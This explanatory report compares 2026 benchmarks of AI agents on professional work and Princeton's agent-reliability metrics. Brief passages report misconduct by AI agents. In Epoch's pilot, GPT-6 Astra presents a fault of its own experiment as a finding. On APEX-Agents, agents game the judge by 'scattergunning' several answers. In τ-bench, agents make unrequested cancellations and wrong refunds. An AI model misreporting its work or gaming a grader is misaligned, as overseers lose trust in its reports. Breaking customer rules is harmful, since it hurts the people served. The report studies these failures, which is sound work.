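The judge overstated acceptance by a factor of 2.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is a perfect match). The Center concludes that such a judge can track relative progress but can't replace people in measuring how much work is good enough.

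The Center explains that judging the work requires the same skills as doing it. To check a 3D model, a judge has to open it in the right program and inspect the geometry from different angles, and agents are still weak at operating such programs. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of the bathroom it submitted, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge could see these flaws only by opening the model.

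The tuning probably made the problem worse. The judge's threshold was based on only about 32 deliverables that people had accepted from the four earlier agents, and hundreds of bad ones. Most of the bad ones may have been easy to recognise. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the judge has to assess more work that looks right but isn't. The agent that criticised the newer models' work before submission may also have contributed. If the worker keeps revising until one AI model approves the work, another is more likely to approve it too, whether or not a client would accept it.

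### Longer projects were no harder

On METR's tasks, agents fail more often as the work gets longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long the professionals had taken, the agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

By contrast, if the failure rate were constant, as in Ord's model, an agent that succeeded on 15.8% of projects of the median length, 11.5 hours, would succeed on about 85% of one-hour projects and fewer than one in a thousand 50-hour projects.

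The likely reason is that jobs that take a person the same amount of time can differ in difficulty for agents from one trade to another. The Center found that agents still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, or try out a video game, which a person can do without much trouble. Yet they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. In software, a longer task is more often a longer series of similar steps, which may be why length predicts failure better on METR's tasks.

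Project length could still matter within a single trade. The three models in the July update had between 15 and 38 accepted projects each, spread over many kinds of work. That is enough to rule out a steep decline in acceptance as projects get longer, but not a gentle one. But giving the agent the shortest jobs first would not have been a good strategy for a client with a mixed list.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

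Epoch AI studies trends in AI, and its staff write research reports, design charts and build data tools. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tested agents on three relatively difficult tasks he had chosen, mostly from his own work, and they failed all three. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the organisation expanded this experiment into a regular series, the Epoch Automation Reports.

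In the October 2026 edition, six models attempted 11 tasks, which included graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account, and roughly the background information that a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

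Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with an average of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported averages of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in that edition met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so their 17-point difference on office work would have been hard to predict from their other scores.

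The best models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or decide what mattered. In October, for instance, Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's usual style. The model put so much information into its chart that the message was hard to find, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. On research tasks in November, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to be wary of automated judges.

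The most instructive failure came from a pilot experiment, a small trial before a full study. GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models, and it limited how many tokens each could use to reach an answer. The limit was so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported this as a key finding about what the models could do, when it was the result of a fault in the experiment.

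### Why 65% of a rubric is still a failed task

Hong and colleagues argue that a score of 65% doesn't mean the agent has done two-thirds of the job, partly because the agents may be satisfying the easier items. For example, the agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every deliverable if an employee had submitted it.

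Fixing the missing items can also take a disproportionate amount of work. In the pilot experiment, a person would have to notice that the missing answers came from the token limit, raise the limit, rerun the tests and rewrite the conclusions. Most of the original report would be of little use. The person would also have to check the correct parts, since nothing in the report distinguishes them from the incorrect ones.

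Errors add up across a rubric as they do across the steps of a long task. Suppose a task has 15 essential requirements and an agent has the same chance of meeting each one, independent of the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 15 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.2% |
| 82% | 5% |
| 95% | 46% |
| 99% | 86% |

Real requirements vary in importance and aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show why Fable could gain 17 points without completing any task to Epoch's standard, and why a smaller gain near the top of the scale could make many more tasks safe to hand over.

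Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its collection because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and the organisation now partly automates that step. That level of reliability was evidently good enough for simple charts. A person can usually see at a glance that a simple chart is unreadable and ask for another, but a badly designed experiment can look fine until someone inspects the settings.

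Hong and colleagues suggest that this threshold may explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores. An agent can improve for a long time without a company giving it any whole task, because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in each deliverable. Once the agent's work is good enough, the company hands over the task, and the economic effect appears suddenly. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* offers some support for this. It cites Epoch AI's polling, which found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

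The same reasoning may help explain the sudden rise on the Remote Labor Index. The automation rate counts only work that is good enough to accept, so it doesn't change when an agent's work improves but remains unacceptable. At launch, Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare agents' deliverables with one another. These comparisons showed that newer agents were producing steadily better work, even though almost none of it was acceptable.

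If the quality of agents' work follows a bell curve, average quality must rise by about one standard deviation to lift the acceptance rate from 2.5% to 15.8%, but by only about 0.8 standard deviations to lift it from 15.8% to 41.3%. The gain between July and November therefore added nearly twice as many accepted projects as all the progress before it, from a somewhat smaller improvement in quality. Under this assumption, progress will appear to slow again as the rate approaches 100%, because the remaining projects will be those where agents' work is furthest from acceptable.

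The threshold applies to handing over a whole task, and an agent that falls well short of it can still be useful. A designer might take the layout from Fable 5.1's cluttered chart, or a researcher might pick one good idea from its list. The threshold also varies between buyers. A jeweller would reject the ring with the crude prongs, but someone who only wanted to see how a marquise-cut stone would look might accept it.

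### What one small organisation's tasks can show

Epoch's tests have an advantage over the Remote Labor Index because the graders work for the organisation that would have used the results. They know its style and its readers, and they can recognise when an apparent research finding is really a mistake in the set-up. Epoch's decision to hand over chart-making is stronger evidence than a high score, since Epoch bears the consequences if the charts are bad.

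But the tasks come from a single research group, and much of its work is unusual, so they can't show how well an agent would handle insurance claims or a company's accounts. Epoch's staff also chose the tasks and set the standard for work they do themselves, and a different employer might have a lower standard. The conditions were stricter than most new employees face, since new employees can ask questions and often revise their first draft.

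Epoch's average weights its 11 tasks equally, so each contributes about nine points, and strong results on two tasks could produce a 17-point lead. GPT-6 Astra's failure on all 11 also doesn't clearly conflict with its acceptable completion of 20.8% of the freelance projects. If it had the same chance of success on each of Epoch's tasks, it would still fail all of them about 8% of the time.

Fable 5.2's results are harder to reconcile. At its 41.3% success rate on freelance work, it would fail 11 tasks in a row only about 0.3% of the time, so Epoch's tasks are probably harder for it or judged by a stricter standard. Part of the reason may be that Epoch removed chart-making from the collection once a model could do it. That made the remaining tasks harder than Epoch's ordinary work, so a model that fails all of them may still be able to do some of the organisation's simpler jobs.

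## Why do tests of professional work give such different scores?

The developers of at least five tests say they measure real professional work, yet the best score on each ranges from 12% to about 75%. Much of this spread comes from differences in which tasks the developers chose and what each score measures.

The table shows the highest published scores. The GDPval score comes from Brand and Burnham, and the APEX-Agents score comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Two come from *Agents' Last Exam* and *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, score pages kept by Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund that test. The last is from *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026).

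| Test | Work covered | Best score | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 74% | GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 75.5% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 55 fields of computer-based work | 47.5% | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Everyday and professional desktop work | 44.3% | Claude Opus 5, 2026 |
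| GDPx | 11 fields chosen for their commercial value | 12% | Best model at launch, November 2026 |

The GDPval score is the oldest, and newer models would probably do better.

### Where the tasks come from

GDPval has the tidiest tasks. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to quote a price. The agent gets the client's request and a price list and returns a spreadsheet. Experts compare it with a professional's version and choose the one they prefer, or call a tie. The agent's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. In the first results, the best models were approaching the experts' quality. The public tasks take an expert a median of 2.34 hours, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026).

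Mercor, a company that hires professionals to create tests and training data, built APEX-Agents to be messier. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each, many of them irrelevant to any given task. The experts estimated that the 480 tasks take about 1.8 hours each, and most need only a written answer. An AI judge checks the answer against about four criteria, and the agent passes if the answer meets all of them. The top score was 24.0% in January 2026 and 30% in February. It later reached 49.6% before Mercor revised the test, according to the company's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards*.

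In OSWorld 2.0, an agent operates a desktop computer. In a typical task, an expense claim, the agent has to follow a PDF guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and collaborators, puts the median time a person needs for a task at 1.6 hours. Trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials and trying the software, wrote about 90% of the 108 tasks. Automatic checks inspect the final state of the computer at an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

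*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley, tests agents on projects that experts had already finished, often over days or weeks. The agent gets a description, the input files, a virtual computer with the necessary software, and five hours to work. Scripts compare its files with a hidden reference, and an AI judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions when a script can't check the work. At launch, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks.

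*GDPx*, which the industry research firm SemiAnalysis launched on November 2, 2026, lists 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners in fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. They think it is a mistake to spread a test across the economy because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can make the most of advanced models. The 12% score therefore isn't an estimate for ordinary office work.

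### How fast did Agents' Last Exam scores rise?

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had an average score of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, including partial credit. The figure of about 26% for GPT-5.5 in mid-2026 is a pass rate, the share of tasks with full marks. Both models attempted the same version of the test, with about 150 public tasks, but the figures use different measures, so they don't show that scores more than doubled in a few months.

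| Model | Pass rate, v1 | Average score, v1 | Pass rate, v1.1 | Average score, v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6% | 47.9% | not listed | not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 53.6% | 30.3% | 48.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% | 43.4% | 71.6% |

When both models are scored the same way, the pass rate rose by 7.6 percentage points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about a dozen tasks, and the average score rose by 11.4 points. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from the team behind the test, gives GPT-5.6 Sol an average score of 53.6 and a pass rate of 30.6%. OpenAI's table also lists 53.6 for that model, which confirms that the table reports average scores.

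The cost of reaching a given pass rate fell much faster. Running GPT-5.5 on all the tasks cost an estimated $602, while OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna passed 25.0% of them for $21.

GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was 8.4 points higher on version 1.1 of the test, which has 122 tasks, than on the earlier version. That difference is larger than the gain from GPT-5.5 to Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate did not rise, so there is no simple way to convert scores from one version to the other.

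Pass rates and average scores are easy to confuse. LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores, shows a gain of 32.6 points on *Agents' Last Exam* between October 23 and November 18. That equals the difference between a 43.2% pass rate for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and a 75.8% average score from Google.

### Full marks or partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 also measures both completed tasks and partial credit. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks but earned 54.8% of the available credit, so it averaged about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is again a partial-credit score, on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. It isn't comparable with the 44.3% in the first table, which counts only completed tasks.

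Partial credit can show progress that a pass rate does not. In version 1 of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 averaged about 29% and GPT-6 Astra about 38% on the tasks they failed.

Sun and colleagues limit partial credit where a single fault would ruin the work. In most of their tasks, the agent has to meet a basic condition before anything else counts. For example, it gets zero if its instructions for a milling machine would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest of the part is.

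### Another person's work or a checklist

GDPval counts ties as well as wins, so GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. More importantly, beating a professional's version doesn't guarantee that the work is good enough to use, since the professional's version may also have faults. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects and requires work that a client would accept. In February 2026, its top score was 4%, while GDPval's was 74%.

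A checklist sets a fixed standard, but it can miss things or be wrong. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) examines a public GDPval task to create a form for assessing grant applicants. The task's checklist requires a yes-or-no question on every topic, but the request explicitly exempts conflicts of interest, so an agent that follows the request could lose marks.

APEX-Agents had a more serious problem. Its judge checked only whether the right fact appeared in the response, so an agent could give several answers and pass if one was correct. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning" and say that Mercor noticed it in July. They point out that a banker normally has to choose a valuation based on either the median or the mean, not submit both.

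Mercor then told agents not to hedge and tuned a new AI judge on criteria that people had marked by hand. Some older models scored more than 20% lower than they had under the old judge. The new judge also wrongly rejects more correct items (8.0%, up from 5.3%), which matters when one rejected item fails the whole task.

Switching to another AI judge can't fix such errors. The company Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval in which a model compares the agents' work and ranks the agents. Brand and Burnham note that this test leaves out the professionals' work, so it can show which agent is better but not how many tasks any of them does as well as a person.

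### Complete or scattered instructions

GDPval gives the agent only the information it needs, usually in the request and a single file. *DAYJOB* (2026) reports that the expert graders still considered only 89% of the public tasks well specified.

APEX-Agents 1.1 is closer to office work because agents have to search for some of the information they need. Mercor cut the test to 80 tasks per field and made sure that each had one correct answer, but it put some of the necessary preferences in messages, spreadsheets and other documents. The agents' instructions mentioned that useful context might be there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15%. When Kimi K3 did search, its success rate on the same tasks was 29.7% higher, so its low score on those tasks came partly from not searching.

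Hiding the instructions made the test harder, but scores still rose overall because the new version removed the ambiguity that had left some old tasks without a clear answer.

### One attempt or several

Most of these scores measure success on a single attempt, which researchers call Pass@1. Pass@4 is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in four attempts, and Pass^4 is the share that it solves all four times. If an agent had a 70% chance of solving each task on every attempt, regardless of earlier attempts, its Pass@4 would be 99% and its Pass^4 would be 24%. An agent that always solved the same 70% of tasks and always failed the rest would score 70% on all three measures.

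Real agents fall somewhere in between. GPT-6 Astra had the highest Pass^4 on APEX-Agents 1.1, at 56.3%, but Claude Fable 5.1 led on single attempts, with 68.6%. Pass@4 might matter to a client who can quickly pick the best of four drafts.

How much a model is allowed to reason before it acts also affects its score. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports APEX-Agents scores for models at their default reasoning setting and warns against comparing them with Mercor's public scores, which use the maximum.

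### The same agent at 82% and 23%

Terminal-Bench contains about 100 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, mostly in software and system administration. Codex with GPT-5.5 solves 82% of them. Agents' Last Exam includes 105 command-line tasks that run on Linux. The same agent passed only 23.3% of these in the original paper and 27.1% in Snorkel AI's later listing.

The two tests set different work. Terminal-Bench tasks take people minutes to hours and come from 6 of the 55 fields in Agents' Last Exam, where tasks take hours to weeks. Sun and colleagues suspect that models have had far more training on work close to programming than on specialised professional work. Leading models averaged about 55% to 85% in computational mathematics, 50% to 55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. Grading doesn't explain the gap between the tests, because programs check the results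 in both, and even with partial credit the agent averages only 49.2% on the command-line part of Agents' Last Exam.

A test's age also affects its scores. Developers make new tests because agents have nearly mastered the old ones, and they deliberately choose harder tasks. Opus 4.8, for example, scored 83.5% on the previous version of OSWorld, where the median task took a person about two minutes. Agents' Last Exam includes 38 tasks that almost every agent failed at launch. The experts who wrote tasks for APEX-Agents could try them on leading agents and revise them until they were difficult. Low scores on new tests partly reflect this selection, so they don't show that agents fail at three-quarters of ordinary command-line work.

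### Training for the test

OpenAI credits part of GPT-6 Astra's gains to "targeted training for professional environments". *WorkGenesis* (2026) shows how such training can work. Its developers started from 65 occupations and used a model, GLM-5.2, to generate 20,000 work tasks. They then trained a smaller model on recordings of GLM-5.2 attempting the tasks. The smaller model beat others of its size on versions of GDPval and APEX-Agents and on a third workplace test.

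It's fair for models to practice on generated tasks, since people train for their jobs too. But these tasks tend to share the tests' format of a clear request, a set of files and one deliverable, so a model may improve more on the tests than at actual office work. Test developers can at least stop models from learning the answers. The Berkeley team keeps about 90% of its tasks private and plans to replace the public ones regularly, whereas all 480 original APEX-Agents tasks are public.

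### From a score to an occupation

Brand and Burnham argue that self-contained tasks can't show that an occupation is automated. They compare tests of professional work with SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in existing software. High scores on that test coincided with a big change in how programmers work, but fixing a described bug is only a small part of the job. Someone also has to decide, for instance, which bugs matter and whether to fix the old system at all.

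GDPval also leaves out parts of some jobs. OpenAI included an occupation if at least 60% of its tasks involved no physical work, so up to 40% can be physical, and the list includes concierges and recreation workers. An agent could match the experts on every GDPval task for a concierge and still be unable to carry a suitcase or calm an angry guest. GDPval has only 30 tasks per occupation, so a score of 74% for a single occupation would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

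Some newer tests address part of the objection. OSWorld 2.0 has a simulated user who can clarify a request, and APEX-Agents 1.1 makes agents look for a firm's conventions. But they still test one task at a time, and none checks whether an agent remembers what a client said two months earlier or notices that a report is no longer needed.

### Thousands of tasks judged by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, covers far more occupations but uses simpler tasks. The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's list of work tasks, used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, and wrote realistic examples of them. More than 40 models produced answers, and people with experience of the job rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge it.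 A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits.

The preliminary results cover over 3,000 tasks and more than 17,000 ratings. About 60% of answers reached a 7. The share ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, though in that last field the study included only tasks that involve text. The share of successful answers also depends heavily on the standard used. For a task that takes a person an hour, the study's fitted curves imply that about 63% of answers were good enough, 52% were at least of average quality, and 28% were superior.

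These rates are much higher than most scores on the agent tests, partly because the standard is lower. The raters imagined a manager's reaction and didn't have to use the answer. The task selection also removed tasks where a language model would be little help.

The leading models' success rate on tasks that take people three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to produce usable answers to an average of 80% to 95% of text-related tasks by 2029. Near-perfect success would take several more years. They treat this as a fast scenario because progress might slow, but their data end before any of the models in the first table came out.

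The study's title refers to two ways automation could arrive. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from nearly always failing at a kind of task to nearly always succeeding, so workers have little warning. In a "rising tide", success rates climb gradually on many tasks at once. Mertens and colleagues tell them apart by how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's curve with β at 1, a task ten times longer than the 50% horizon has a 9% chance of success. In the MIT data, making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate only from 60% to about 52%. Mertens and colleagues conclude that most text-based work looks like a rising tide, although the slope differs between kinds of job.

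Time horizons are also a poor guide to progress when task length hardly affects success, because a small improvement is then enough for models to reach the same success rate on tasks twice as long. The study finds that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 3.8 months, close to METR's recent estimates. In the same data, success rates on tasks of a fixed length rose by only 8 to 11 percentage points a year, and the failure rate would take 2.4 to 3.2 years to halve.

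However, scores can rise quickly even when task length barely affects success. Length also made little difference on the Remote Labor Index, where the top score more than doubled between July and November 2026.

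## Does an agent succeed every time, and can it tell when it has failed?

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time may complete the same eight tasks in ten on every attempt, or it may have an 80% chance on each task. An employer can plan around predictable failures much more easily than random ones, but an average score doesn't show which kind an agent has. Researchers at Princeton University measured this and other aspects of reliability in 15 models released up to May 2026 and found that reliability had improved more slowly than average success. Agents had become better at judging how often they succeed overall, but many still couldn't tell which of their results were wrong.

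### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a manager tries two agents on the same ten recurring tasks. The steady agent always completes the same eight and fails the other two, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing each task every time it tries.

Outcome consistency captures the difference. If p is an agent's success rate on one task over repeated attempts, that task scores (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's outcome consistency is the average over all T tasks:

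C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

For the steady agent, p is either 1 or 0, so every task scores 1 and the average is 1. For the erratic agent, p is 0.8 on every task, which gives 0.6², or 0.36.

The manager can use the steady agent because, after a few rounds, it is clear which two tasks it can't do, and a person takes those over. The erratic agent gets all ten right only 11% of the time and fails on different tasks from round to round, so someone has to check every deliverable every round. It is useful mainly where checking is quick and retrying is easy, as with code that comes with good tests.

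Pass^k, a measure from the simulated customer-service benchmark τ-bench, also shows when an agent is inconsistent. It is the share of tasks that the agent solves on all k attempts. If an agent has probability p of solving a given task on each attempt, its pass^k for that task is p^k, while its pass@k, which requires only one success, is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
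| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| Pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

Pass@5 makes the erratic agent look almost perfect. Pass^5 is closer to what happens when the agent works unattended.

### How the Princeton researchers measured reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew their framework from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Engineers in these fields require more than good average performance. Aviation, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The researchers found four concerns common to these fields and turned them into twelve metrics for agents.

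| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out alike | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether success survives changed conditions | Tool faults, altered data formats, rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
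| Safety | How much harm the agent does | Rate of rule-breaking, severity |

The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one correct answer, that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves an airline's customers and can change bookings and issue refunds, and a program checks the final state of the database. Because 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, the researchers used only the other 26.

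The protocol called for five runs of each task. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice in models that had that option. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. Agents often run with some randomness in normal use, so the study may overstate their consistency.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. The table combines four Princeton sources: the Gemini results in *Provider*, the GAIA results for GPT-5.5 in *Agent*, and two detailed profiles, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

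| Model and release date | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
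| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

### The same task again

GPT-5.5 was fairly consistent on τ-bench but much less so on GAIA. Princeton University's *Benchmark* lists GAIA results for 15 agents, with outcome consistency ranging from 0.58 to 0.84.

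An older range of 30% to 75% still circulates. It comes from *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint. The preprint's formula mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so four successes in five counted no better than two in five. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the researchers corrected it in the final version.

With few runs, agents also look more consistent than they are, because an erratic agent sometimes gets the same result every time by luck. The erratic agent's true outcome consistency is 0.36, but its average score would be about 0.49 with five runs per task and about 0.57 with three. The published τ-bench scores appear to come from three runs per task, not five. GPT-5.5's accuracy equals 62 successes in 78 attempts at 26 tasks, and its outcome consistency of 0.829 is exactly what three runs would give if five tasks had mixed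 results. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 had six such tasks, so the difference between the two models' consistency scores comes from one task.

An agent can be highly consistent and still perform badly. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that small model from 2024 an outcome consistency of 0.76 with an accuracy of only 20.5%, because it failed most tasks every time. On GAIA, the weakest agent tied with three of the strongest for the highest outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and they suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task. Pass^k avoids this problem because an agent scores only if it succeeds.

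The cost, time and similar quantities an agent needs for the same task also vary from run to run. The resource score measures how consistent they are. It is e^(−v), where v is their standard deviation divided by their average. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, so these quantities typically varied by about half their average, which makes it hard to budget for a large batch of tasks.

### Broken tools and typos

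To test robustness, the researchers made tools fail on purpose. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests. Fault robustness compares accuracy with and without the faults:

R = min(accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% would score 0.9. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or higher, and the other scored 0.62.

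This test was easier than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent itself encounters an error on about 2% of calls. Over a 20-call task, it has about a one-in-three chance of encountering any errors. The high scores therefore show that agents can cope with an occasional error, but not whether they can cope with a service that is down for hours.

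Rephrasing the instructions lowered accuracy more. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task the way people type, with abbreviations, fragments and typos. A question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" On GAIA, the agents kept between 66% and 100% of their normal accuracy. Even the agent with the highest overall reliability kept only 77%, so its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%.

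When the wording changed, GPT-5.5 lost none of its accuracy on τ-bench and GPT-5.2 lost about 13%. Rabanser and colleagues think rewording matters less on τ-bench than on GAIA because a request to an airline leads to a small set of possible actions, however the customer words it. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can send the agent off on a different web search, and the misunderstanding then grows. GPT-4o, which did the rewording, may also have caused some of the loss. The researchers told it to preserve all the information, but any detail it dropped would count against the agent.

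Office requests are often more like the rewritten questions than the originals. A manager who types "nov sales same as last time, no internal stuff" expects the same report as one who writes out the request in full.

### Can an agent tell which results are wrong?

After each run, the researchers gave the model a record of its actions and asked it to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. They chose this method because ordinary customers can also use it, while most providers don't give customers access to a model's internal probabilities.

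Calibration measures whether the stated confidence is right on average. The researchers sorted the runs into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its actual success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (share of runs in the group × |success rate − average confidence|)

Suppose an agent is 90% confident in half of its results and gets 70% of them right, and is 60% confident in the rest and gets 60% of those right. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 10 percentage points, so its calibration is 0.90.

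An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone find its mistakes. If it succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence every time, a manager can't tell which runs to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence ratings separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a random successful run received a higher rating than a random failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

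Calibration has improved in recent models. On τ-bench it rose from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Discrimination also rose, from 0.57 to 0.72, although the newer figure is based on only 16 failed runs. On GAIA, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was far more accurate and better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was worse at picking out its failures, with a discrimination score of 0.57 compared with 0.75.

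Even with a discrimination of 0.75, a manager would miss many errors. Suppose an agent produces 100 reports, 20 of them wrong, and the manager checks the 30 with the lowest confidence. If the confidence ratings follow bell curves, the manager finds about 12 of the wrong reports, twice as many as by checking 30 at random, but the other eight or so go out unchecked.

The calibration score penalizes underconfidence and overconfidence equally. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. Most employers would prefer that to overconfidence, since unnecessary checks do less harm than a wrong figure presented to the board. On τ-bench, all the agents were overconfident, including the best-calibrated Claude models. Newer models may be overconfident too, judging by their preference for their own work in Epoch AI's November tests.

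### Why safety has its own score

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly to mean that the harm from an agent's mistakes stays within limits. On τ-bench, they had an AI judge look for broken rules in the record of each run, such as a wrong refund, a cancellation that the customer hadn't requested, or a failure to verify the customer's identity. The judge rated the severity of each error, which became a weight of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how bad it is when it does:

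S = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

If a run has several violations, only the worst counts. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench runs, with an average severity of 0.6, which gives a score of 0.96. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of runs and scored 0.55. For every model, the most common violations were mistakes with money, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount.

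The researchers leave this score out of the overall average because rare disasters would barely change it. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would score 0.99. They recommend treating any drop in safety as a separate reason not to deploy an agent.

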